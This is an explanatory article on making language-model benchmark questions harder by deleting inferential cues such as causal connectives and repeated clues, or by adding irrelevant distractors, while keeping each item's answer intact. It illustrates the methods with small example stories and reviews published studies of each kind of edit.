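# Making language model tests harder by removing cues or adding distractors

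## How one test question can be made harder in two different ways

Researchers usually test large language models, which are computer programs that generate text, with benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) defines a benchmark as a curated selection of questions and answers for measuring a model's performance. Once models answer nearly everything on a benchmark correctly, its designers need harder questions, which they can make by editing existing ones. They can delete wording that gives the answer away, or keep the wording and add facts that have no bearing on the answer. Either edit can lower a model's score, but for different reasons.

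Evaluators call a single question or problem an item, or a "test item" in *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that work together on AI testing. Here, an item also includes any text needed to answer the question. Accuracy is the share of items a model answers correctly.

Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, represent benchmark results as a table with one row per model and one column per item, holding a 1 for each right answer and a 0 for each wrong one. Accuracy is the average of a row, so it doesn't show which items the model got right. NIST's *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in February 2026, gives an example from its work with 22 frontier models. A set of models averaged roughly 83 percent on each of two reasoning tasks,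 one about small tables of data and the other about whether logical arguments are valid. Results on the data-table task varied more between questions, but less between attempts at the same question, than results on the logic task. The averages don't show this difference.

Knowing which questions a model failed does not explain why it failed them. A question may be hard because it takes many steps, because the text is long, or because most of the text is irrelevant, and many benchmarks vary these factors together. Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2025), in *CogniLoad*, criticize several tests of reasoning over long texts for this. One test combines multi-step problems with a fixed proportion of irrelevant material, so an evaluator cannot tell which of the two caused a failure. Their own puzzles let an evaluator adjust each source of difficulty separately.

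Removing cues and adding distractors can lower a model's score by the same amount. Suppose a model scores 90 percent on a set of questions. One designer deletes helpful wording from the originals, another adds irrelevant facts to them, and the model scores 70 percent on each new version. A developer would have to do different things to fix the weakness in each case.

### Evidence, cues and distractors

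Take an item with a short text, a question about that text and one correct answer. The *essential evidence* is the facts in the text without which nobody could work out the answer. An *inferential cue* is anything in the text that points to the answer but that a designer could remove while the essential evidence still settled it. Some cues are redundant clues, which repeat information that the rest of the text already contains. Others are causal function words, small words or phrases such as "because", "so" and "therefore" that announce a causal link. A *distractor* is an added fact that leaves the correct answer and its support unchanged. (In a multiple-choice test, people often use "distractor" for the incorrect choices. Those are "wrong options" here.)

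A designer can make a test question harder by deleting cues or adding distractors, while leaving the rest of the text unchanged. If the original text consists of essential evidence (E) and cues (C), deleting the cues leaves E, adding distractors (D) gives E + C + D, and doing both gives E + D. Versions of an item that share their question, answer and essential evidence, and differ only in cues or distractors, are *matched versions*. They require *answer preservation*, which means that an edited item must still have the same single correct answer and a reader must still be able to reach it from the text.

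These letters stand for information rather than sentences, so one sentence can contain both evidence and a cue. The evidence also depends on what the reader already knows, since few gardening texts explain that weed killer can kill a houseplant.

### One story in four versions

The question for every version below is "Why did the fern die?" and the answer is that weed killer left in the can poisoned it.

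| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Full | Mara fills a can that had held weed killer. The can still smells of weed killer. She waters the fern with it, so the fern dies. |
| Cue-reduced | Mara fills a can that had held weed killer. She waters the fern with it. The fern dies. |
| Distractor-added | A neighbour's radio is playing. Mara fills a can that had held weed killer. The can still smells of weed killer. She waters the fern with it, so the fern dies. The fern had cost nine pounds. |
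| Both | A neighbour's radio is playing. Mara fills a can that had held weed killer. She waters the fern with it. The fern dies. The fern had cost nine pounds. |

The full version is easy because it mentions weed killer twice and uses "so" to mark the watering as the cause of death. In the cue-reduced version, the reader has to connect the can to the fern's death without that help. "Cue-reduced" is more accurate than "cue-free" because the watering still comes just before the death, which suggests the cause.

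The distractor-added version keeps the cues and adds mentions of a radio and a price. Neither has a plausible connection to a dying fern, so a reader can ignore both without losing useful information. The last version removes the cues and adds the distractors, which lets a designer check whether the combined effect equals the sum of the two separate effects.

A model that answers the full version correctly but fails the cue-reduced one may have been showing *cue reliance*, which means getting answers right because of the cues rather than by working from the essential evidence. A drop in accuracy alone does not establish this.

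### Edits that break the item

These definitions are easy to violate. Suppose a designer, looking for more cues to cut, takes the cue-reduced version and deletes "that had held weed killer". Now Mara fills a can and waters the fern, and the fern dies. Without the only mention of the poison, a reader might guess at overwatering or disease, and no guess is better supported than another. The edit removes the evidence needed to answer the question, so the item is no longer a harder version of it.

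The same deletion would do less damage in the full version, because the can would still smell of weed killer. The essential fact is that the can had weed killer in it, and either sentence can convey that. (The sentence about the smell also adds that some residue remained, which most readers would have assumed anyway.) A designer therefore has to check each deletion against the text that will remain, since two deletions that are each safe alone can together remove an essential fact.

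Small words that look like grammatical filler need the same care. Deleting "so" leaves everything the reader needs in the story, but if "with it" is deleted, the reader can no longer tell that Mara used the contaminated can to water the fern.

Language models do not reliably fail questions that lack the information needed to answer them. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) used yes/no questions about cause and effect generated by CLadder, a program released in 2023. They removed probabilities that the questions depend on, in one condition all of them, which left too little information to calculate the answer. The frontier models they tested in 2026 still scored 11 to 21 points above the 50 percent expected from guessing, which Clarke and colleagues attribute to superficial patterns in how the program builds its questions. A test designer who removes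 too much information may therefore see respectable scores and wrongly conclude that the questions still contain enough to work out the answer.

People can also make the opposite mistake and call a sound question broken. *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* (2026) lists a CLadder question as having insufficient information. In the question's invented world, jyka affects yupt, yupt affects kwox, and there are no other causal relationships. The probability of kwox is 3 percent with or without jyka. The question is whether jyka positively affects kwox through yupt, and CLadder's answer is no. The paper's objection is that the text gives no probabilities involving yupt. But yupt is the only route from jyka to kwox, so if jyka makes no difference to kwox overall, it makes none through yupt. The answer therefore follows from the text. Reviewers can test whether evidence is missing by trying to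 derive the answer without it.

Adding a sentence can also go wrong. Suppose the designer adds "The cat digs in the fern's pot." Like the sentence about the radio, this is a household detail, but it also introduces a rival cause, since digging can damage the roots and kill the fern. The weed killer is still the likelier explanation, but its support is weaker, and a model that blames the cat has weighed the evidence differently from the designer rather than fallen for an irrelevant fact. Even an irrelevant fact can cause confusion if it is in the wrong place. If the sentence about the radio came just before "She waters the fern with it", the nearest candidate for "it" would be the radio.

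In arithmetic problems, a designer can guarantee that added distractors won't change the correct answer. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, build each problem as a network of quantities, some of which depend on others. They first fix the chain of calculations that leads to the answer, then add extra quantities that nothing on the chain depends on. Ordinary prose has no such network, so for a story like Mara's somebody has to read every version and confirm that the answer still follows.

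Some edits make a question harder without removing cues or adding distractors. In *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose reasons why some questions are harder than others, then had questions edited to match those reasons. In one example, a shopper buys three kinds of clothing for $243. The harder edition adds three shirts at $15 each. The shirts are new evidence that changes the correct total to $288, so the two editions are not matched versions. Across 17 models, all with under 30 billion parameters, edits meant to raise difficulty cut average accuracy on grade-school maths questions from 45.0 to 29.8 percent. This is good evidence that rewriting can control difficulty, but it is weak evidence about the effect of cues or distractors because many of the edits changed the work a solver has to do.

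### Editing an item and picking a hard one

A designer can also make a benchmark harder by removing the easy questions, without editing any of the others. This is selection, and the resulting scores can look just like those from edited questions. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, kept 1,696 of its 2,665 items after filtering them by how well a pool of models had done. One mid-ranking model scored 72.0 percent on the full set and 59.0 percent on the items that were kept. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) points out that a benchmark score depends on how the questions are spread over difficulty as well as on how well the model performs.

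Using models to select items adds a further complication. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, describes a rule that keeps an item only if fewer than half of a four-model panel answer it correctly. Suppose exactly one of the models other than model A gets an item right. The item is removed if A also gets it right, since that makes two of four, and kept if A gets it wrong. Because such items are kept only when A fails them, taking part in the vote can never raise A's score on the remaining items.

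A more basic problem for studying cues and distractors is that selected items can differ from rejected ones in many ways at once. The hard ones may be longer, need more steps, or concern obscure topics. Matched versions of a question differ only in the words the designer changed. Benchmarks sometimes use both methods. *DetectBench* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has one difficult set made up of its longest and most complex detective puzzles, and another made by padding puzzles with unrelated text.

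Underneath this is an ambiguity in the word "difficult". Many benchmark designers mean a failure rate. *SSP-Bench* (2026), a framework for testing safety, security and privacy, defines an item's difficulty as the fraction of models that fail it. Cui and colleagues use a more refined measure from educational testing, the Rasch model, which estimates a difficulty *b* for each item and an ability *θ* for each test-taker together:

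P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *θ*))

When a test-taker's ability equals an item's difficulty, the chance of a right answer is one half, and it rises as ability increases relative to difficulty. This separates the difficulty of the item from the ability of the test-taker, but it still describes each item's difficulty with a single number, *b*, so the fern story with reduced cues and the one with added distractors could have exactly the same *b*.

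A failure rate also depends on who is taking the test. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5 percent of the 43 puzzles for which all three human judgments were wrong. NIST likewise found that the difficulty labels question writers had assigned in a science benchmark were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the 22 models tested.

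Some questions have high failure rates because they are flawed. *ARCH-B* (2026) tested 2,200 candidate questions on Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Pixtral Large and GPT-4.1. All four models missed 147 questions in the pool that went on to manual review, and *ARCH-B* treated such questions as potentially difficult, ambiguous or invalid until a person had checked them. About 1 percent of the maths questions that Cui and colleagues analysed had a faulty reference answer, and that defect had a larger effect on measured difficulty than any of the other leading explanations.

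The other meaning of "difficult" concerns the text itself. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 scales for rating what a question demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a subject, and a language model applies them to each question. The ratings do not depend on which models are later tested, and neither do counts of cues and distractors. The cue-reduced fern story, for example, lacks a "so" and a second mention of weed killer whichever model reads it. An evaluator has to run a model on both versions to find out whether the cue-reduced one is harder for that model, and a strong model may well get both right.

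## Removing words that announce a cause

In "The river flooded, so the road closed," the word "so" marks the flood as the cause. "Because" does the same when the effect comes first, as in "The road closed because the river flooded." These causal function words are connectives, which join clauses or sentences and show how they relate. "But" and "then" are also connectives. If a test designer deletes the causal word, the reader has to infer the link from the events and general knowledge.

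People easily infer a causal link when no word announces it. In *Causal inference*, a review of experiments on human readers, Wei and Knoeferle (2023) give the example of rain and a wet street. A writer can join the two with "so" or rely on what readers know about rain. In one experiment they describe, people answered the question "Do aspirins relieve headaches?" faster after reading that Sharon took aspirin and her headache went away than after reading sentences linked only in time. They had apparently already recalled that aspirin relieves headaches to connect the sentences.

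The review also describes two steps in reading a causal sentence. The reader first joins the clauses, which "because" speeds up, and later checks the causal link against world knowledge, which slows reading towards the end of the sentence. Without "because", the reader has less help joining the clauses and has to rely more on world knowledge.

Removing these words need not make the text sound odd. *Form and function* reports that causal relations rarely have explicit connectives in a large collection of newspaper text, perhaps because readers assume a causal link by default. However, *Can gestures speak louder than words?* cites experiments in which people better understood texts that contained more connectives.

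### Making the edit

The test designer first has to find the causal words, and a simple text search will also match words that aren't causal in context. "Since" can mean "from that time on", and the "so" in "so tired" marks degree. Verbs and phrases such as "led to" or "the reason was" also signal a cause, so a test that keeps them still has strong cues.

Next the designer splits or rejoins the clauses. "Therefore" is usually easy to remove, because it is an adverb and the sentence stands without it. With "so", a full stop can replace the comma and the connective. "Because" is harder to remove. Deleting it from "The road closed because the river flooded" gives "The road closed. The river flooded.", which is grammatical but makes the flood seem to come after the closure. The designer could swap the sentences, but the order of events is itself a cue. It is safer to put the cause first in both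 versions, by writing the full version with "so" and then deleting that word.

Grammar checks should include pronouns. When "Because she was late, Ana took a taxi" becomes "She was late. Ana took a taxi", "she" seems to refer to someone other than Ana.

Finally, the designer has to check that a reader can still infer the cause, ideally by asking people who have not seen the original. A dataset offers a method to adapt. Miliani, Auriemma and colleagues (2025), in *ExpliCa*, wrote or adapted 600 pairs of sentences and joined each pair with "so", "because", "then" and "after", in both orders. They left out causal verbs and pronouns that referred back, so that the connective was the only linguistic cue to the relation. Fifteen native English speakers rated each of the 4,800 results for acceptability from 1 to 10, and the connective with the highest average decided whether a pair counted as causal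 or temporal. (Pairs with low ratings throughout counted as unrelated.)

A test designer could collect the same ratings for a cue-reduced text. If people rate "then" as highly as "so", the text probably supports only a sequence. A high rating for "so" is weaker evidence, since it shows that the proposed cause is plausible but not that it is more plausible than every other cause. Miliani and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o, and even the best struggled to reach 80 percent accuracy. The models tended to confuse temporal relations with causal ones, so models of that generation would have been poor substitutes for the human raters.

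### When only a sequence of events is left

Suppose an item reads "The bell rang at noon, so Tomas locked the gate" and asks why Tomas locked the gate. Without "so", it reads "The bell rang at noon. Tomas locked the gate." The bell may have been his signal, or he may have been leaving for lunch. The only evidence in the text for the first explanation is that the bell comes just before the locking, so the edited item no longer has a clear answer.

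The designer can repair the item by adding "Tomas had orders to lock the gate at the noon bell" to both versions. The orders and the bell then explain why Tomas locked the gate, and "so" becomes a cue that the designer can remove. Adding the sentence only to the edited version would give the two versions different evidence.

Deleting connectives from real prose often changes which relation readers see between clauses. In *What Causes the Failure of Explicit to Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition?*, Liu, Wan and Strube (2024) deleted the connectives from 100 random examples in the Penn Discourse Treebank, a collection of newspaper text annotated with how clauses relate. Two trained students then labeled the relations again, and their label differed from the original in 37 examples. Some of these differences may be ordinary disagreement, since the students did not always agree with each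 other. The sample also covered all kinds of relation, not only causal ones. Even so, it would be reckless to delete connectives automatically and assume that the original answers still hold.

The examples failed in three ways. In some, a different relation replaced the original one. In one text, a bank's stock plummeted and "then" management recommended suspending dividends. Without "then", Liu and colleagues read the suspension as the reason for the fall, which reverses the order of events and creates a causal link the writer had not stated. Other examples became ambiguous. In one, executives decided to sell a business "after" Japanese competitors took a dominant share of the market, and without "after", "because" fits equally well. In the remaining examples, readers could no longer see any relation.

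Liu and colleagues also studied what makes a connective risky to delete. They trained a classifier on examples without connectives, then measured how much its internal representation of each example changed when the connective was present. The connective's grammatical role mattered most. Conjunctions, such as "because", were riskier to remove than adverbs, such as "therefore". Removal was also riskier in short clauses than in long ones, which is a problem for test designers because test items are often short.

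### When the connective is the evidence

One could object that removing "because" removes information, not just a hint. If "Tomas locked the gate because the bell rang" becomes "The bell rang. Tomas locked the gate," the text no longer states why he locked it.

*WUGNECTIVES* (Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues, 2025) tests models on sentences about invented things, which a model cannot know anything about beforehand. From "Because I love leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes", a reader can conclude that wugs are leafy vegetables. Replacing "because" with "although" reverses the conclusion. Without a connective, the reader cannot tell whether wugs are leafy vegetables.

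The test has 740 such sentences, each in 12 differently worded prompts, which makes 8,880 questions with a chance score of 50 percent. Brubaker and colleagues ran 17 open models of up to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 families. On causal connectives, 13 of the 17 scored at least five points above chance both on those that introduce a reason and on those that introduce a result. Only one, a version of Qwen2.5 trained to write out its reasoning, scored above 75 percent on both. All 17 were at chance on connectives such as "although", which cancel an expected cause. Larger models did no better overall, but size did help when real things replaced the invented ones.

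So these models could infer some new facts from a causal word alone, but not reliably. The result also shows that a causal function word can be essential evidence. Deleting it from an item that depends on it would make the question unanswerable, so a lower score would not indicate whether the model relies on cues.

The objection therefore applies to the wug example and to the version of the Tomas story without his orders, but not to cases like the story of the fern and the weed killer, where the remaining text is enough to determine the answer. The causal word counts as an inferential cue only in cases of this last kind.

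Removing a word such as "so" usually turns a stated causal link into one that is only very likely. How likely depends on what the reader knows, and a model that has never learned that aspirin relieves pain may fail the edited item through ignorance. Stories that contradict common knowledge are harder still to edit. In a story where rain dries the streets, "The streets were dry because it had rained" may be the only sentence that establishes this, in which case "because" has to stay. The edit works best where the text and widely shared knowledge together leave no plausible alternative to the intended cause.

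### What older models did with small words

Models from around 2021 often could not recover a causal word from the text around it. In *Pragmatic competence of pre-trained language models through the lens of discourse connectives*, Pandia, Cong and Ettinger (2021) hid the connectives in newspaper text and had eight models choose the missing word from 66 candidates. The best model, a large version of RoBERTa, was right 66 percent of the time overall but only 34 percent of the time for connectives that introduce a result, such as "so" and "therefore".

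*Counterfactual reasoning* (Li, Yu and Ettinger, 2023) reports experiments from 2022 that changed the small words in a text but kept the suggestive content words. One context began "If the pets were vegetarians", the other "Because the pets are vegetarians". The text then stated what people in fact feed the pets, and the models chose between fish and cabbages. Fish is the correct answer for "if", which implies that the pets are not vegetarians, and cabbages is correct for "because". On a large set of such sentences, BERT preferred the answer equivalent to fish 53 percent of the time in both contexts, and the rates for GPT-2, RoBERTa and MPNet changed by less than ten points. GPT-3's rate fell from 47.6 percent with "if" to 32.2 percent with "because". Li and colleagues concluded that most of the models were mainly following trigger words such as "vegetarians". Deleting "because" from a test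 might therefore not lower the score of a model like BERT, since it was already ignoring the word.

In *Constructions Are So Difficult That Even Large Language Models Get Them Right*, Zhou, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) studied a use of "so" that is especially risky to delete. In "I was so happy that I cried", happiness caused the crying. Without "so", the sentence means that crying caused the happiness. "It was so big that it fell over" becomes ungrammatical without it. "I was so certain that I saw you" expresses no causal link with or without the word.

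GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 had to decide whether the shortened sentence followed from the original. They answered correctly less than 10 percent of the time when the deletion had reversed the cause, and about 90 percent of the time when it had not. They also tended to infer causal links that did not exist. On the "so certain that" sentences, GPT-4 correctly denied a causal link only 15 percent of the time. These models are long out of date, but the sentences are still a good test for any newer model that a designer wants to use to check edited items.

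### Causal words compared with causal verbs

Wu, Wu and colleagues made a later comparison in their position paper *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (June 2025), using whole passages from Wikipedia, news, and medical and scientific writing. They sorted causal expressions into explicit ones, such as "because", "therefore" and "due to", and implicit ones, such as "trigger", "lead to" and "contribute to". They rewrote each text with the cause first and with the effect first, and added further information and intermediate events to make the task harder. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1, Gemini 1.5 and Falcon-40B, all released before 2025.

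Wu and colleagues scored the models on recall, the share of true causal links that a model finds, and precision, the share of the links it reports that are true. A model that calls everything causal has perfect recall and poor precision. Models generally did better with explicit expressions. Some did significantly worse when the effect came before the cause, especially with implicit expressions. Models with higher recall often had lower precision. GPT-4o tended to report a causal link, while Falcon-40B tended to deny one. The paper shows the scores as charts and describes the direction of these differences but not their size.

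This is weak evidence about removing causal words, because the implicit texts still contain them. "The storm triggered a flood" is hardly less direct than "The flood happened because of the storm". Other words in the implicit group, such as "influence" and "encourage", express a weaker causal link than "because", so the two groups can differ in meaning as well as in wording. A clean test would use matched versions of each text, with the same meaning but different wording.

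In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues kept the causal wording and added text to simple sentences of the form "Because (Entity 1), so (Entity 2)". They call the added text redundant information, though most of it did not repeat a clue. It included background, irrelevant details and intermediate events. Adding it only before or only after the causal pair made little difference. Adding it at both ends lowered precision and recall somewhat, and putting it between cause and effect lowered them most. Both scores gradually fell as the insertion grew from under 10 words to as many as 150, or from one or two extra entities to nine or ten. An explicit "because" therefore did not prevent these models from making errors when cause and effect were far apart. But the experiment cannot show whether distance, length or content lowered the scores, because the insertions changed all three together and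 an intermediate event may be part of the causal story.

The paper's title makes a much larger claim, which rests partly on mathematics. A language model predicts each word from all the words before it:

P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

A causal graph instead predicts each variable only from its direct causes. If rain wets the ground and wet ground makes people walk carefully, then knowing that it rained doesn't help predict how people walk once the state of the ground is known, but a language model still takes the word "rain" into account. The model may still be able to represent causes, because the formula holds for every possible sequence of words, as Wu and colleagues note, and a model can learn to give an earlier word no weight.

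*Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) uses "explicit" in yet another sense, calling a text explicit if it names the events in the causal chain, whatever connectives it uses. For all models, F1 (a score that combines precision and recall) was about half as high on the least explicit texts as on the most explicit. Some events may not appear at all in the least explicit texts, so this result is more about missing evidence than missing cues.

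### Why one deletion matters and another does not

A Japanese study from October 2026 comes closer to a clean deletion test. Tomisaki, Mikami and colleagues (2026), in *Japanese Discourse Structure Analysis Based on Segmented Discourse Representation Theory Using LLMs*, trained two versions of Llama 3, each with 8 billion parameters, to label how clauses in a conversation relate. The conversations came from players building structures in the game Minecraft, and GPT-5.1 had translated them from English. For each new clause, the model saw the preceding clauses and the correct relations among them. The researchers then deleted one connective at a time from the test data and compared F1 before and after:

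F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. A model with perfect precision that finds half of the true cases has an F1 of 0.67.

Deleting "demo" ("but") cut the F1 for the Contrast relation from 0.73 to 0.11 in one model and from 0.77 to 0.14 in the other. Even if every Contrast label in the first model's output had still been correct, an F1 of 0.11 would mean it found only about 6 percent of the contrasts. The other deletions seemed to do much less harm.

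| Deleted word | Relation scored | F1 before and after | Original predictions that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| demo ("but") | Contrast | 0.73 → 0.11 | 2 of 46 |
| sorekara ("and then") | Narration | 0.89 → 0.90 | 31 of 46 |
| dakara ("so", "therefore") | Elaboration | 0.77 → 0.77 | 41 of 42 |

*Results for the standard Llama 3 model of Tomisaki and colleagues.*

Part of the difference comes from how often each word appeared in its relation. The test data had only 68 Contrast relations, and "demo" appeared in 46 of them, so losing those cases was bound to ruin the score. By contrast, only 36 of the 693 Narration relations contained "sorekara". Removing the word changed a third of the predictions involving it, yet the overall F1 did not fall. Because an average over a whole relation can hide an effect on the edited items, it is better to count how many answers changed on those items alone.

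Removing "dakara", by contrast, changed almost none of the predictions. The model evidently used other information, especially the relations among earlier clauses. Removing those relations lowered the average F1 across all relations from 0.81 to 0.47, while hiding the wording of the earlier clauses lowered it only to 0.75. F1 for contrast fell only from 0.73 to 0.66 without the earlier relations, because the new clause still contained "demo".

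The unchanged 0.77 is weak evidence that models can recognise a cause without "dakara" ("so"). In these conversations the word mostly introduced Elaboration, where one clause adds detail to another, and the researchers measured the effect of deleting it on that relation. In other tests too, deleting a connective should lower performance when it is the main sign of a relation, and have little effect when the context supplies the same information.

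### A right answer that the model does not give

The studies so far judged models by their answers or by the words they preferred. In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (May 2026), Ding and Zhang also examined the models' internals. They used 80 yes/no causal questions from the CLadder generator that must be answered from the text even though it contradicts common sense, for example by describing a world where smoking prevents lung cancer.

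While processing a question, a language model computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. Ding and Zhang trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the answer from a hidden state. They trained it only on questions that agree with common sense and applied it unchanged to the 80 that do not. Across eight models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral and DeepSeek families, the probe predicted the answer supported by the text at least 96.9 percent of the time, while the models' own yes/no answers were right only 35 to 52.5 percent of the time. This gap of about 50 points is called "causal tongue-tie."

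Ding and Zhang tested whether the probe was detecting only causal vocabulary, using 20 items for one model, Qwen2.5-14B. When they removed causal verbs from questions whose correct answer was yes, the probe still indicated a causal link in all 20. When they added the claim that "a causes b" where the evidence pointed the other way, the probe indicated the false link in none. Explicit causal words were thus neither necessary nor sufficient for the pattern. However, these controls covered verbs such as "cause" and "affect", not "because" or "so". The template also allowed only one correct answer per item, which makes the perfect scores less impressive.

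With an older template, the probe wrongly accepted a direct causal link in every item where two things only shared a cause. Ding and Zhang then wrote stricter items that separated direct causes from shared causes and from mere correlation. The probe and the model's ordinary answers were both right on all of these, so the stricter items strengthen the case for the probe but don't reproduce the gap between the two.

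Question format had a large effect. On the items that contradict common sense, Qwen2.5-7B scored 26.3 percent when asked whether one thing caused the other, and 98.8 percent when choosing between the two causal directions. A model that fails a yes/no question after a designer removes "because" may therefore have inferred the link but still answered wrongly. Asking the versions with and without "because" in both formats would help separate a failure to infer the cause from a failure to express it.

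## Removing repeated clues without removing the evidence

Unlike a connective, a repeated clue can fill a whole sentence, so a designer who deletes it can easily remove evidence too. The risk depends on the kind of repetition. A text can contain the same sentence twice, state one fact in two ways, or give two separate facts that point to the same answer. Only the last kind gives a careful reader more evidence than a single fact stated once.

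### What a second clue is worth

Suppose a story makes Lena and Omar equally likely to have broken a window. There are muddy bootprints under the window, which are four times as likely if Lena did it as if Omar did. A reader can update on a clue by multiplying the odds by this ratio:

odds after = odds before × P(clue if Lena did it) / P(clue if Omar did it)

Even odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 80 percent. A second clue, a glove caught on the window frame, is also four times as likely if Lena did it. If the two clues are independent, meaning that for a given culprit the presence of one doesn't change the probability of the other, the ratios multiply. The odds are then 16 to 1, a probability of about 94 percent.

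A second copy of the sentence about the bootprints doesn't change the odds. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) recalls Wittgenstein's example of a man who buys a second copy of a newspaper to check a story he doubts. A paraphrase, such as "Someone in muddy boots had stood under the window", also adds nothing if it reports the same fact. But if a neighbour reports the bootprints separately, the reader has better evidence that they were there, so the clue is no longer a pure repeat.

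Many clues partly repeat other clues. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated how much evidence such clues add in an artificial setting. Each source gives three reports on a yes/no fact, and each report is right 65 percent of the time. Dependence is measured by how strongly the reports correlate in being right, from 0 (independent) to 1 (copies).

| Dependence | Worth of three agreeing reports, in independent reports | Resulting probability, from even odds |
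|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 65% |

Shao and colleagues also tested what happens when models treat every report from one source as a repeat. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probabilities. When told to count each source only once, both models followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their answers were then typically off by about 20 percentage points. A test designer who keeps only one report from each source discards evidence in the same way.

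Deleting the glove from Lena's story therefore makes the item harder even for a perfect reasoner, who would still name Lena but with 80 percent confidence instead of 94. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, in proportion to the probabilities they compute. A model that computed these probabilities perfectly and answered this way would drop from 94 to 80 percent accuracy even if it did not rely on cues.

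### A copy can help a model anyway

Repeating text word for word adds no information, but it can still raise a model's score. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by giving them each question twice in a row. In tests from February and March 2025, without step-by-step reasoning, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 combinations of model and benchmark and never significantly lowered it. On a task that asks for the 25th name in a list, repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21 to 97 percent.

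Their explanation is that these models process text from left to right, so the representation of an early word cannot reflect later words. In the second copy, the representation of every word can reflect the whole question. Padding the question with full stops to the same length did not help, so the gain did not come from extra length. When the models reasoned step by step, repetition made little difference, with 5 improvements, 1 decline and 22 ties. A newer test, *PARTREP* (2026), found an average gain of over 1.6 points for Qwen 2.5-3B, a small model, though repetition lowered scores on some benchmarks.

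If accuracy falls after a designer deletes a copied clue, the model may have been using the evidence in both versions and processed it better when it appeared twice. These experiments repeated whole questions, and repeating one sentence may have a much smaller effect. A designer can check by running both versions with step-by-step reasoning, which mostly removes the benefit of repetition.

### The deletion test

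The standard test for a redundant clue is to delete it and check whether the remaining text still determines a single answer. *ZebraLogic* (2025) automates this test for logic puzzles about who lives where, who owns what and so on. Its generator starts with many true clues and removes them one at a time, putting a clue back if a solver finds that a second solution has become possible. It stops when no more clues can be removed, so every remaining clue is needed to determine the answer. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) uses the same procedure.

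A clue can pass this test without repeating anything. Say Ida, Raj and Tom live in houses 1 to 3, numbered from left to right, and the clues are:

- Ida lives in house 1.
- Raj lives directly to the right of Ida.
- Tom lives in house 3.

Any two of these clues determine all three positions, but no single clue does. Any one clue can therefore be deleted, but the other two then become essential. The designer has to repeat the test after every deletion, as with the weed killer in the fern story.

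A deletion that passes the check can still make the reasoning longer. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* measures how difficult a false claim is to reject by the smallest number of clues needed to rule it out. With all three clues, the one placing Tom in house 3 is enough to rule out "Raj lives in house 3". Without it, a reader has to combine the other two. Deleting clues can raise this number but never lower it, so a designer could compare it before and after an edit to see whether the solver now has more to do.

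When designers remove a clue from ordinary prose, they need to check both that the answer stays the same and that the remaining text supports it as strongly as before. Lena is still the most likely culprit without the glove, but the case against her is weaker, so deleting the glove would pass the first check and fail the second. The second check is unnecessary for logic puzzles, where the clues either prove the answer or they don't.

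### Deleting examples from language puzzles

*Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2026) applied a deletion test to 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. Each puzzle gives phrases (16 on average) in an unfamiliar language with English translations, and asks the solver to translate new ones. The examples are supposed to contain everything a solver needs.

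For each example *j*, they calculated a Question Damage Score:

D(*j*) = number of questions that need at least one word found in example *j* and in no other example

If the score is zero, the example counts as redundant. In a puzzle about Abawiri, a language of New Guinea, the example meaning "the child's earth" is redundant because both of its words appear in other examples. In a puzzle about Pali, an ancient Indian language, only one example contains *hoti* ("is"), and answering two of the questions requires it. In 46 of the 53 puzzles, at least one example had a score above zero. In the other seven, any single example could be removed.

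Majmudar and Filatova then made two new versions of each puzzle, one missing a randomly chosen example and the other missing the highest-scoring example. They tested three models in March 2026 and told them to answer "N/A" if a question could not be solved.

| Model | Original | Random deletion | Highest-score deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.425 | 0.407 | 0.406 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.313 | 0.241 | 0.293 |
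| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.730 | 0.697 | 0.662 |

*Average share of answers that exactly matched the official ones, counting "N/A" as wrong.*

Only Gemini's fall after the highest-score deletion was statistically significant. Small falls are to be expected, because each deletion damages only some of a puzzle's questions. More surprisingly, the models hardly ever declined to answer. GPT-5.4 never gave up on a puzzle because of a deletion, and Gemini did so only twice.

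Gemini, given the answer key, also judged whether each shortened puzzle was still solvable. On 21 puzzles, it scored at least as well on a version it had judged unsolvable as on the original, and on seven of these it scored higher. On the Cherokee puzzle, its score rose from 0.70 to 0.90. Majmudar and Filatova suggest that models may remember published puzzles or know something of the languages. The three models still scored between 0.15 and 0.27 with no examples, which supports this explanation.

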